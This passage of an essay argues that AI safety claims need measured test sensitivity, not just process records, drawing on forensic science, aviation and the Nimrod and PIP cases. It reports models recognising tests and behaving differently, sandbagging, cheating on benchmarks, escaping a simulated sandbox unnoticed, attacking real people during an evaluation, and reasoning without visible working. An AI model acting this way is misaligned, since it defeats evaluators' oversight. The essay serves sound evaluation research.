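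A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and how much this matters depends on the claim. If a model did something in a test, it can do it, whatever it believed at the time. A claim about how often it does something becomes less certain, though evaluators who know the direction of the difference can still set an upper or lower bound. Claims that a model rarely deceives people or hides its abilities are the most vulnerable, since a model could easily suppress those behaviours when it recognises a test. Some tasks have no counterpart in ordinary use, so nobody can estimate the difference and the claim remains undetermined. Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that models need not be "aware" in any deep sense for these problems to arise, as long as the test conditions change what they do.

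No procedural record can reveal whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, since its log can be identical to that of a model that always behaves well. A transcript may help if the model writes down its suspicion, but models often don't. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 expressed such a suspicion in about 9% of transcripts. Separately, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that the model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark and 16% of a set of destructive coding tasks, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The percentages come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of this recognition does not appear in transcripts.

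Transcripts may also become less informative. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability may not need to write down its suspicion that it is being tested.

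AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The evaluators therefore had very few runs without that thought to compare the others with. The figure doesn't show how often the model would have behaved differently outside a test.

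Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript for whether test awareness had affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema credits the company with a serious effort to measure awareness but objects that it gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers who know only the 43% figure can't tell whether to expect worse behaviour from the released model, or how much worse.

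Researchers can measure part of the effect with little work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice calls the work "very tentative" because it took a couple of days and used a single environment for the comparison. Both versions of the task were tests, so the experiment shows how the model responds to an explicit label, and its cheating rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 34%.

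Test awareness does not always make models look safer than they are, and in one case it had the opposite effect. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

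Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from near zero to close to American levels within a few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of this evidence is about behaviour, while the invented company's claim is about capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is what the model tends to do. A model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon (a capability) but refuse (a propensity).

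AISI's tests show how much a model's capability can differ from its behavior. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt. But it refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better measure of whether the model could get out, while the 16% is closer to what it would do when told to escape, at least in this pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

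A refusal is easy to recognise and exclude, but sandbagging, in which a model fails on purpose while pretending to try, is much harder to spot. Every rule-out claim based on a low score therefore depends on the assumption that the model made a real effort. The invented company has no evidence for this assumption. It could look for some by offering the model a reason to succeed, or by training it on similar exercises and seeing whether its score rises sharply.

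Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and test what a model knows when they want to learn how it behaves. Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In an example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the question describes the model learning from an email that its developer will retire it tomorrow, then asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A model working as an agent, with access to company files and the ability to run commands, might instead come across the news in one line of a chatty email, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it to choose between copying itself and staying put.

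A developer that relies on the questionnaire has to assume that the answers predict what the same model does with tools, and that they do so across the many situations in which people will use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the first assumption is unsafe because answering questions and using tools differ too much in their inputs, available actions, feedback and internal processing. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Even so, whoever uses the questionnaire should have to show that the answers predict behavior, because a model that has learned which answers people approve of would give those answers whether or not it would act on them.

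### What forty failures can rule out

Now suppose that the exercises are a perfect measure of hacking ability, the model tries its hardest, and it fails all forty. That is a better result for the company than the two successes it reported. If each exercise is an independent draw from the networks named in the claim, and the model has the same chance *p* of success on each, the chance that it fails all forty is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

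1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%.

Even if all forty attempts had failed, the company could not have excluded a success rate of about 7% at the usual confidence level. Two succeeded, so the same method gives an upper bound of about 15%.

A small success rate is not reassuring if the attacker can try many times. Someone who points the model at 100 networks, with an independent 5% chance of success at each, will get into at least one with probability

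1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A model with a 5% success rate would fail all forty exercises about 13% of the time. The company would need about 5,800 exercises with no successes to be 95% confident that the model had less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The arithmetic holds only if the exercises are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the forty exercises are really five network layouts with eight minor variations of each, and a model that fails one variation nearly always fails the other seven. Even if the company followed the protocol perfectly and reported forty exercises, it would have learned about as much as it would from five, and the upper bound after forty failures would rise from 7% to about 45%.

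The 99% figure also depends on where the 5% comes from. If the model has a 5% chance of breaking into any network each time it tries, at least one of 100 attempts at the same company will almost certainly succeed. But if the model can always break into one network in twenty and never into the rest, 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen network would have only a 5% chance of success. One attempt at each of 100 networks would still almost certainly breach at least one. A bank assessing its own risk therefore needs a different calculation from a government assessing whether anyone will be hacked, even if both use the same test.

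The bounds also hold only for tasks like those sampled. If all forty exercises use small Linux networks, the 7% bound applies only to small Linux networks. The calculation puts no limit on the success rate on a large Windows network, and testing more small Linux networks would not change that. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. Questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Random sampling from a defined range of tasks would justify the calculation for that range, but few benchmark designers use it.

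A test can also have too few hard tasks. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR said it could not set an upper bound without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the trend from earlier models and partly because of information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable way to form a judgement, and METR was clear that the tests alone did not support it.

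### How the setup changes the score

A test score depends on the model and on its prompts, tools, memory, time limits and number of attempts. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results. The difference of nearly 30 percentage points came from how the testers connected the model to the test.

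The AI vendor MindStudio, discussing a similar result for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, sees nothing inherently unfair in an adapted setup. If a product normally keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, a test that does the same arguably reflects real use. MindStudio objects that OpenAI compared the adapted score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% but behind the 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the adapted setup.

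A standard setup is best for comparing models, since it gives them all the same conditions, but it is a bad basis for a rule-out claim. If a company had decided that any score below 80% on some dangerous task was safe, a model with these two results would pass with one setup and fail with the other, even if the evaluators followed their protocol both times. The claim depends on how the model performs with the best setup that a user or thief could plausibly build. An intruder wouldn't have to accept the invented company's one-minute limit on commands.

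### One success, consistent success and useful work

Some claims require a model to succeed every time rather than just once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference by testing 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

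For the best models, simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. A model that gets 97% of independent tries right will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. The researchers also deliberately built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. This makes the questions good for finding weaknesses, but the scores don't estimate how often a model fails at easy questions in general.

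Kelly and colleagues want to know whether people can rely on a model, so they focus on its worst performance, but someone trying to rule out a danger should look at its best. An airline that wants a model to read instruments would be right to worry about the 85.8%, while an attacker needs the model to succeed only once. If a developer averages a model's attempts at a dangerous task and reports a low mean, it has measured how reliably the model succeeds and has not shown that the model is incapable of the task.

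Even a reliable score may not predict performance outside the test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject and shows Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. Anyone who used the overall index to choose a model for software engineering would have picked the wrong one.

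Epoch found a wider gap when it tested newer models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the index, but when Epoch staff graded the two models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 17 points more. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings, weaknesses that a benchmark of short questions with fixed answers would rarely expose. However, two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

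One organisation's work is a small sample of all work, and Epoch's choice of tasks affects the average. In an earlier round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already usually do it acceptably, which made the remaining set harder. They also warn against reading 65% as 65% of the way to automation, since models may be meeting the easier requirements first.

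Failing to meet an employee's standard also doesn't show that a model is harmless. Epoch would reject or revise work that met only 65% of its requirements, which is the right test for deciding whether to hand over a job. But a network intrusion plan that met 65% of its requirements could save a skilled intruder weeks, because the intruder could fix the rest.

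## Which claims only measurement can support

Many of the claims in the invented company's report don't need an experiment. A signed log is the right evidence for a claim that five penetration testers ran the exercises in March, and running the exercises again would not show who ran them the first time. Other claims in the report need different kinds of evidence, and a log does very little to support them.

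| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Five experienced testers ran all forty exercises | Logs, names and signatures |
| Accuracy of a test | A dangerous model would have completed at least ten | Runs on systems or people whose ability is already known |
| Absence of a capability | The model cannot break into a defended network | A test of known sensitivity that covers the networks in the claim |
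| Rate | The model helps with fewer than 1% of harmful requests | A count over a representative sample, with a margin of error |
| Help to users | The model barely improves a novice's chances | A comparison group without the model |
| Transfer | The model will behave in use as it did in the test | Results for the same behaviour in both settings |
| Acceptable risk | The remaining risk is worth taking | A judgement, informed by measurements |

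A fingerprint study shows why careful work alone can't support a claim that something is absent. CSAFE (2025), a forensic research centre at Iowa State University, reports that examiners who searched a database for the source of test prints made no false matches. But they found no match for 41% of the prints, although the right finger was in the database. The search software had offered the correct candidate in only two of these misses, so the examiners did their own step almost perfectly. Anyone who took "no match" to mean that the person was not in the database would often have been wrong.

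Claims about how much a model helps users need a baseline. Suppose 20 novices use a model while attempting a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and eight succeed. That figure means little without a second group of 20 who try it without the model. If seven of them succeed, the model seems to have added almost nothing, though with groups this small the true benefit could still be about 35 percentage points. The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a comparison with a group using today's other AI models would measure something different, and would probably make the new model look less dangerous.

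Acceptable risk is different because no experiment can settle it. Rushby (2006), in *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, shows where aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours could come from. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly 10 million hours in total, and society wants to lose none of them. If each aircraft has ten critical subsystems, and each subsystem can fail catastrophically in ten ways, then each kind of failure can be allowed to happen about once in a billion hours. This calculation depends on somebody having decided that losing no aircraft is the right goal.

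### The argument from forensic science

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, made the general case for measurement in a dispute about criminal trials. Its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, assessed methods that link evidence such as fingerprints, hairs, bullets and bite marks to a particular source.

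An expert might truthfully tell a jury that two DNA samples both have exactly 174 units in a certain stretch of a gene, but this is weak evidence that they came from the same person, because more than 99.9% of people have a fragment of that length. The meaning of a match depends on how often samples from different people look alike, and an examiner cannot work that out by judgement. PCAST therefore requires measurements of any method's false positive rate (how often it declares a match between samples from different sources) and sensitivity (how often it finds a match that exists).

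Many forensic methods depend on an examiner's judgment. PCAST wants these methods tested in "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many samples whose origin the researchers know. It says that professional societies, certification, accreditation, standard protocols and codes of ethics cannot replace such studies, and points out that pseudoscientific fields have them too.

Microscopic hair comparison shows that a method can fail even when people use it correctly. In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 170 hair comparisons from real cases. In 11% of the comparisons where examiners had declared a match, the hairs came from different people. PCAST notes that the examiners may have applied the method correctly, because hairs from different people sometimes look the same. If so, a reviewer could not have told the false matches from the true ones by reading a log of the examiners'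 steps.

A measured rate can still mislead if researchers count the wrong things. PCAST imagines a method that gives 990 inconclusive results, ten false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Its false positive rate is 1% of all tests but 100% of the conclusive ones. An AI developer that counts a model's refusals as failed attempts understates the model's ability in the same way.

### One error in 11 million

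A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because it had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and only one was known to be wrong. PCAST calls this an obvious fallacy, since the witness assumed that every error had come to light.

Let *e* be the true share of identifications that are wrong, and *d* the chance that a wrong one is ever discovered. The number of known errors in 11 million identifications is then about

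11,000,000 × *e* × *d*.

One known error in 11 million fingerprint cases is consistent with a true error rate of one in 11 million if every error is discovered, or one in 1,000 if only one error in 11,000 is. Nobody can tell from casework which rate is right, because the true source of the prints isn't independently known. When the FBI later tested examiners on prints of known origin, the error rate was roughly one in several hundred.

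A second examiner's signature doesn't establish that the first examiner was right. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint to an American in Oregon with "100 percent certainty". A second examiner, who knew what the first had concluded, confirmed the match. Spanish authorities could not confirm it, and the man, whom the FBI had held for two weeks, was innocent.

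AI developers could easily repeat the 11-million mistake. A company that has declared twenty models safe and heard of no disaster may have been right every time, or it may have missed a capability that nobody has used yet or that somebody has used without the company finding out.

### A valid method and a valid use of it

PCAST distinguishes two kinds of validity. "Foundational validity" means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. "Validity as applied" means that a particular examiner used the method reliably in a particular case. The first corresponds roughly to the sensitivity *s* in the earlier calculation, and the second to *r*, the probability that the team ran the test properly.

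Records are important for the second question, and PCAST wants laboratories to open their notes and procedures to review. But it also requires evidence that the examiner can apply the method, which comes from testing that person on samples with known answers. So records alone can't settle even the second question. The same applies to AI evaluators, whose skill at elicitation affects the score. Their qualifications are evidence of training, but testing them on a model with a known hidden ability would show whether they can find it.

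People, like models, may perform differently when they know they are being tested. PCAST therefore recommends slipping test samples into ordinary casework, though in 2016 it thought requiring this everywhere was not yet realistic. Smith (2026), in *Rifling Through the Evidence*, reports that the head of the Houston Forensic Science Center began giving examiners such disguised tests in 2015.

### What forensic practitioners objected to

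Many practitioners were furious. The FBI (2016) complained that PCAST had made up its own criteria, had not explained how many studies were enough, and had left out numerous published studies that seemed to qualify. PCAST (2017) checked the last complaint by asking for the missing studies. Twenty-six parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, but PCAST had already reviewed the vast majority. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, eventually said it had no further studies to offer.

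The objection to the number of studies PCAST required is stronger. PCAST wanted at least two properly designed studies, and firearms analysis had one, which put the false positive rate at about 1 in 66 and possibly as high as 1 in 46. The cutoff at two is arbitrary. Skene (2018), in *Up to the Courts*, points out that validation builds up gradually and that judges can limit an expert's testimony without excluding it. But this helps only fields that have begun to measure, and PCAST found no study that supported bite-mark analysis.

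Other critics appealed to practitioners' experience and reputation. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) objected that the working group included no forensic practitioners, and wrote of the respect these disciplines had earned in over a century in court. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee's *Response to the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2016) introduced its sixteen members by citing their combined 307 years of experience. Practitioners could have helped to design realistic studies, but they rarely learn from casework whether their conclusions were correct. Even if the panel was biased, that would not change whether a study exists.

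The deepest disagreement was over whether a field needs such studies at all. Many organisations told PCAST that validity could be established in other ways, but none named a way that would work for methods based on human judgement. A committee that covers hair comparison conceded that nobody knew the method's error rate, yet denied that this made the discipline "any less scientific". The Department of Justice later rejected the idea that only black-box studies can establish error rates. The Department has a point if it means that measurement can take other forms. PCAST itself accepts that researchers can validate a fully specified method by measuring the accuracy of each step, but that is still measurement, which certificates cannot replace.

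Mark Perlin, who developed a program for analysing mixed DNA samples, argued that nobody needed to test it because it was mathematically impossible for its approach to implicate the wrong person. PCAST replied that the mathematics was sound but relied on assumptions about DNA samples that could be false. In a New York murder case, Perlin's program and a rival had reached different conclusions about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. A theoretical argument that an AI model cannot do something faces the same difficulty, because even if the proof is correct, somebody has to check that it describes the real model.

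Fingerprint specialists worried that too much focus on black-box studies, which measure examiners' accuracy, would take money from research into more objective methods. PCAST agreed that this research was now the better investment for fingerprints, because earlier black-box studies had already been done. It said that fields without such studies could also develop an objective method, as long as they stopped testifying on the basis of the old one. This seems right for AI as well. Researchers may reasonably prefer studying how models work to building more tests, but that research cannot support a claim that a model is safe until it succeeds.

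The dispute did lead to more measurement. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a study that gave 156 fingerprint examiners 100 pairs of prints each. New firearms studies typically report error rates of about 1% or less, which Faigman (2022), in *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed*, calls "amazingly low" and distrusts. In some older firearms studies, the correct gun was always among the options, so examiners could find it by elimination. PCAST found that this design had understated false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold. Outsiders could identify the flaw because the researchers had published their methods.

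### Failures too rare to count

PCAST's principle is hardest to apply when failures are so rare that no feasible test would reveal one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work through the case of a flight computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the chance of failure per hour stays constant, the average time to a failure is

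10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or about 1.14 million years. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is, then watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

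*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

So a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more. For a chatbot that has had a million conversations without a catastrophe, the same formula gives only about a 0.1% chance that the next billion will also pass without one. Most people would be more optimistic, perhaps with good reason, but their optimism would come almost entirely from what they believed before the million conversations.

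Littlewood and Strigini consider whether a good development process could justify those beliefs, and conclude that a process record can support "only modest claims". Suppose a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For an observer who again starts out ignorant, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, or a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old products were that reliable. They find that adding a long, failure-free test helps but makes no dramatic difference.

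Nobody is entitled to claim a failure rate of one in a billion if it can't be measured, however good the paperwork. Engineers can instead design systems that rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection must get it from separate safety systems. An AI developer could likewise limit who has access to a model and monitor what it does, instead of claiming that it almost never does anything terrible.

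Developers should also check that a failure is too rare to measure before they give up on measuring it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. Most claims about dangerous capabilities require far less than a billion hours of testing. To learn whether a test catches 20% or 90% of dangerous models, evaluators need dozens of trials and some models known to have the capability.

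### Why process has worked in aviation

Civil aviation seems to be a counterexample. Littlewood and Strigini quote a certification standard for aircraft software whose drafters looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors. They found none they trusted enough, so they set no numerical requirement and gave guidance on good practice and documentation. *Design for Validation* quotes a British regulator's admission that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Airliners that depend on such software have now flown for decades, and software errors have caused very few crashes. Those aircraft would not have entered service if regulators had insisted on measuring the failure rate first.

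The record is not perfect. Rushby describes a 2005 fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 with two fuel-control computers. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that computer couldn't send its data. Further backups didn't start because the computers had not reported that both had failed. Still, a process that produces software this good deserves an explanation.

Rushby argues that following prescribed methods works well in stable or slowly changing fields, because each edition of a standard can include the lessons of the last, but less well when problems and methods are new. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers have more reason to trust a simple design, or one that makes only small changes to an older design with a long record in service. Aircraft also have backups, and pilots can sometimes recover from a fault.

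Aviation also involves a great deal of measurement, but most of it happens after aircraft enter service. Airlines fly millions of hours, crashes are hard to hide, and investigators look for their causes. Regulators can trust the certification process partly because they have seen what happened to aircraft that went through it. They still don't know which parts of the process make aircraft safe. Rushby finds little evidence about which of the required analyses and reviews are effective, or that doing more of them is better.

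Frontier AI shares few of these conditions. Developers train new models every few months, partly to get abilities the old ones lacked, and behaviour can change greatly between models whose version numbers differ only slightly. The benchmark label in peralice's experiment, for example, greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but hardly affected Fable 5.1. A process that produced an accurate verdict on one model may therefore fail on the next.

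AI developers get quick feedback on some errors and little on others. If a model writes buggy code, millions of users will find out within days, and the developer can learn from their complaints. If a developer wrongly rules out a dangerous capability, it may hear nothing for years, like the FBI with its 11 million identifications, or it may find out through a disaster. Aviation's experience therefore gives some support to process evidence about ordinary faults in a model that changes little between versions, but almost none to a claim that a new model cannot help someone build a weapon.

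### When expert judgement counts as evidence

Expertise still has value. Skene gives the example of a car mechanic who replaces a fuel pump and then tries to start the engine. If the diagnosis was wrong, the car won't start and the customer will complain. Years of such corrections are good evidence that the mechanic can diagnose engines.

In 2008, a firearms examiner told the American judge Jed Rakoff that his error rate was zero. When asked how that could be, the examiner explained that in every case where he had testified, "the guy's been convicted". He had plenty of experience and a kind of feedback, but the convictions partly reflected his own testimony and could not reveal his mistakes.

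Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, goes further and tells judges to give experience no weight in validating a method. That is too strict for the mechanic, though about right for the examiner. A better rule is to count expert judgement as evidence for a factual claim when someone has measured how accurate those experts are on similar questions. The mechanic's customers do this informally, but measuring forensic examiners' accuracy requires a study.

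A test must be hard enough and include enough cases to support a claim about error rates. Koehler notes that laboratories use most forensic proficiency tests to meet accreditation requirements, and that a leading manufacturer of the tests warns against using the results as error rates. PCAST quotes that company's president as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". An expert who makes no mistakes in 100 independent cases could still have an error rate of 3%, and one who makes none in ten could have a rate of 26%.

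AI companies could measure the accuracy of their experts' judgements in the same way. They could show evaluators early test results from older models, ask whether each model had a certain ability, and compare the answers with what people later got those models to do. The evaluators must not know the outcome, and the set should include models that turned out more capable than they first seemed. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 would be stronger evidence if the company had tested the same people's judgements of earlier models this way.

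Experts without a measured track record can still suggest what to test and notice when a result looks odd. Somebody also has to decide whether a risk is worth taking, and that decision can't be checked against a known correct answer. A signature is useful evidence in that case because it shows who decided.

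## How records displaced measurement in aviation, medicine and toxicology

A signature on a safety document can make people more confident than the evidence allows. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe a wider version of this problem, in which safety activities provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They call it "probative blindness", after the legal term for evidence that helps establish whether something is true. They find it in daily safety work as well as in hindsight after accidents, and they want organisations to look for it in their current activities.

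A safety activity is completely blind in this sense if it would end in approval as often for a dangerous system as for a safe one. In the earlier calculation, this means the sensitivity *s* is zero, so approval does not change the odds that the system is dangerous.

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a companion paper, Rae and Alexander observe that safety analysts trust experts over laypeople and several opinions over one, and that they use special techniques to draw out and combine those opinions. These practices raise confidence in the analysis, and Rae and Alexander ask whether that confidence is justified. The cases of an aircraft, a breast implant and a chemical in food packaging show what can happen when it is not.

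### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a pipe heated to about 400°C, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

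Eighteen months before the fire, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case concluding that the aircraft was safe to fly. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry project team that ran the fleet carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, backed the work as independent adviser.

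The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both groups. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

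There had been warnings before the fire exposed the gap. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress. The Review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had gone 30 years without a fire of this kind, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free running would give it a 30/35 chance of going five more, leaving about a one in seven chance of a fire. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, had also fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the modified design had only 12 years of service when work on the safety case began. On that count, the chance of a fire within five years rises to 29%. These figures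 are for an observer who knows nothing else about the aircraft. The engineers knew much more, but that included the leaks, which made a fire more likely.

BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) apologised for failings in "our application of our internal processes and procedures". That explanation is partly right, since a team that had followed its own procedure would not have signed off a list with 40% of its hazards open. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, doubts that stricter compliance would be enough. He complains that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance, and quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

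Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wants to keep them. He recommends that the armed services write them in-house, keep them short, rename them "Risk Cases", and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. The new name seems unlikely to change much by itself. Involving the crews is a better idea, because they see the leaks. At RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, nobody had contributed to the safety case and very few people knew that it existed.

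### PIP breast implants

PIP, a French company, sold silicone breast implants across Europe. Under EU law, the manufacturer declares that its implants meet the legal requirements, and a "notified body", a certifier designated by a national government, assesses and audits the manufacturer's quality system. PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose audits and certificate were the records behind the claim that the implants complied with the law.

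The audits did not establish what was inside the implants. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed after the discovery. She sued the certifier because PIP had become insolvent.

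Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records, but must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* adds that the Court gave notified bodies discretion over how they do their work, as long as they act with all due diligence. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Defective medical devices*, note that the Court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them.

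Under the ruling, a certifier must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but it has no general duty to make the checks most likely to produce that evidence. A manufacturer that wants to cheat can prepare for announced visits, and it writes its own quality documents. In this case, the manufacturer would have had more trouble explaining an invoice for industrial silicone, and even more trouble explaining a chemical analysis of the gel.

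French courts were tougher on the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a judgment that had cleared the company, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent.

PIP committed fraud, which the Nimrod case did not involve in the same way. Fraud is a different fault from substituting records for measurement, which happened one step later, when surgeons and patients took approval of PIP's quality system as evidence about the implant. Certificates for AI management systems could be misread in the same way, because they concern how a company organises its work. The PIP case also shows that an audit of procedure can miss even the dishonesty it is meant to catch if the auditor sees only documents that the dishonest party controls.

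### Good Laboratory Practice and bisphenol A

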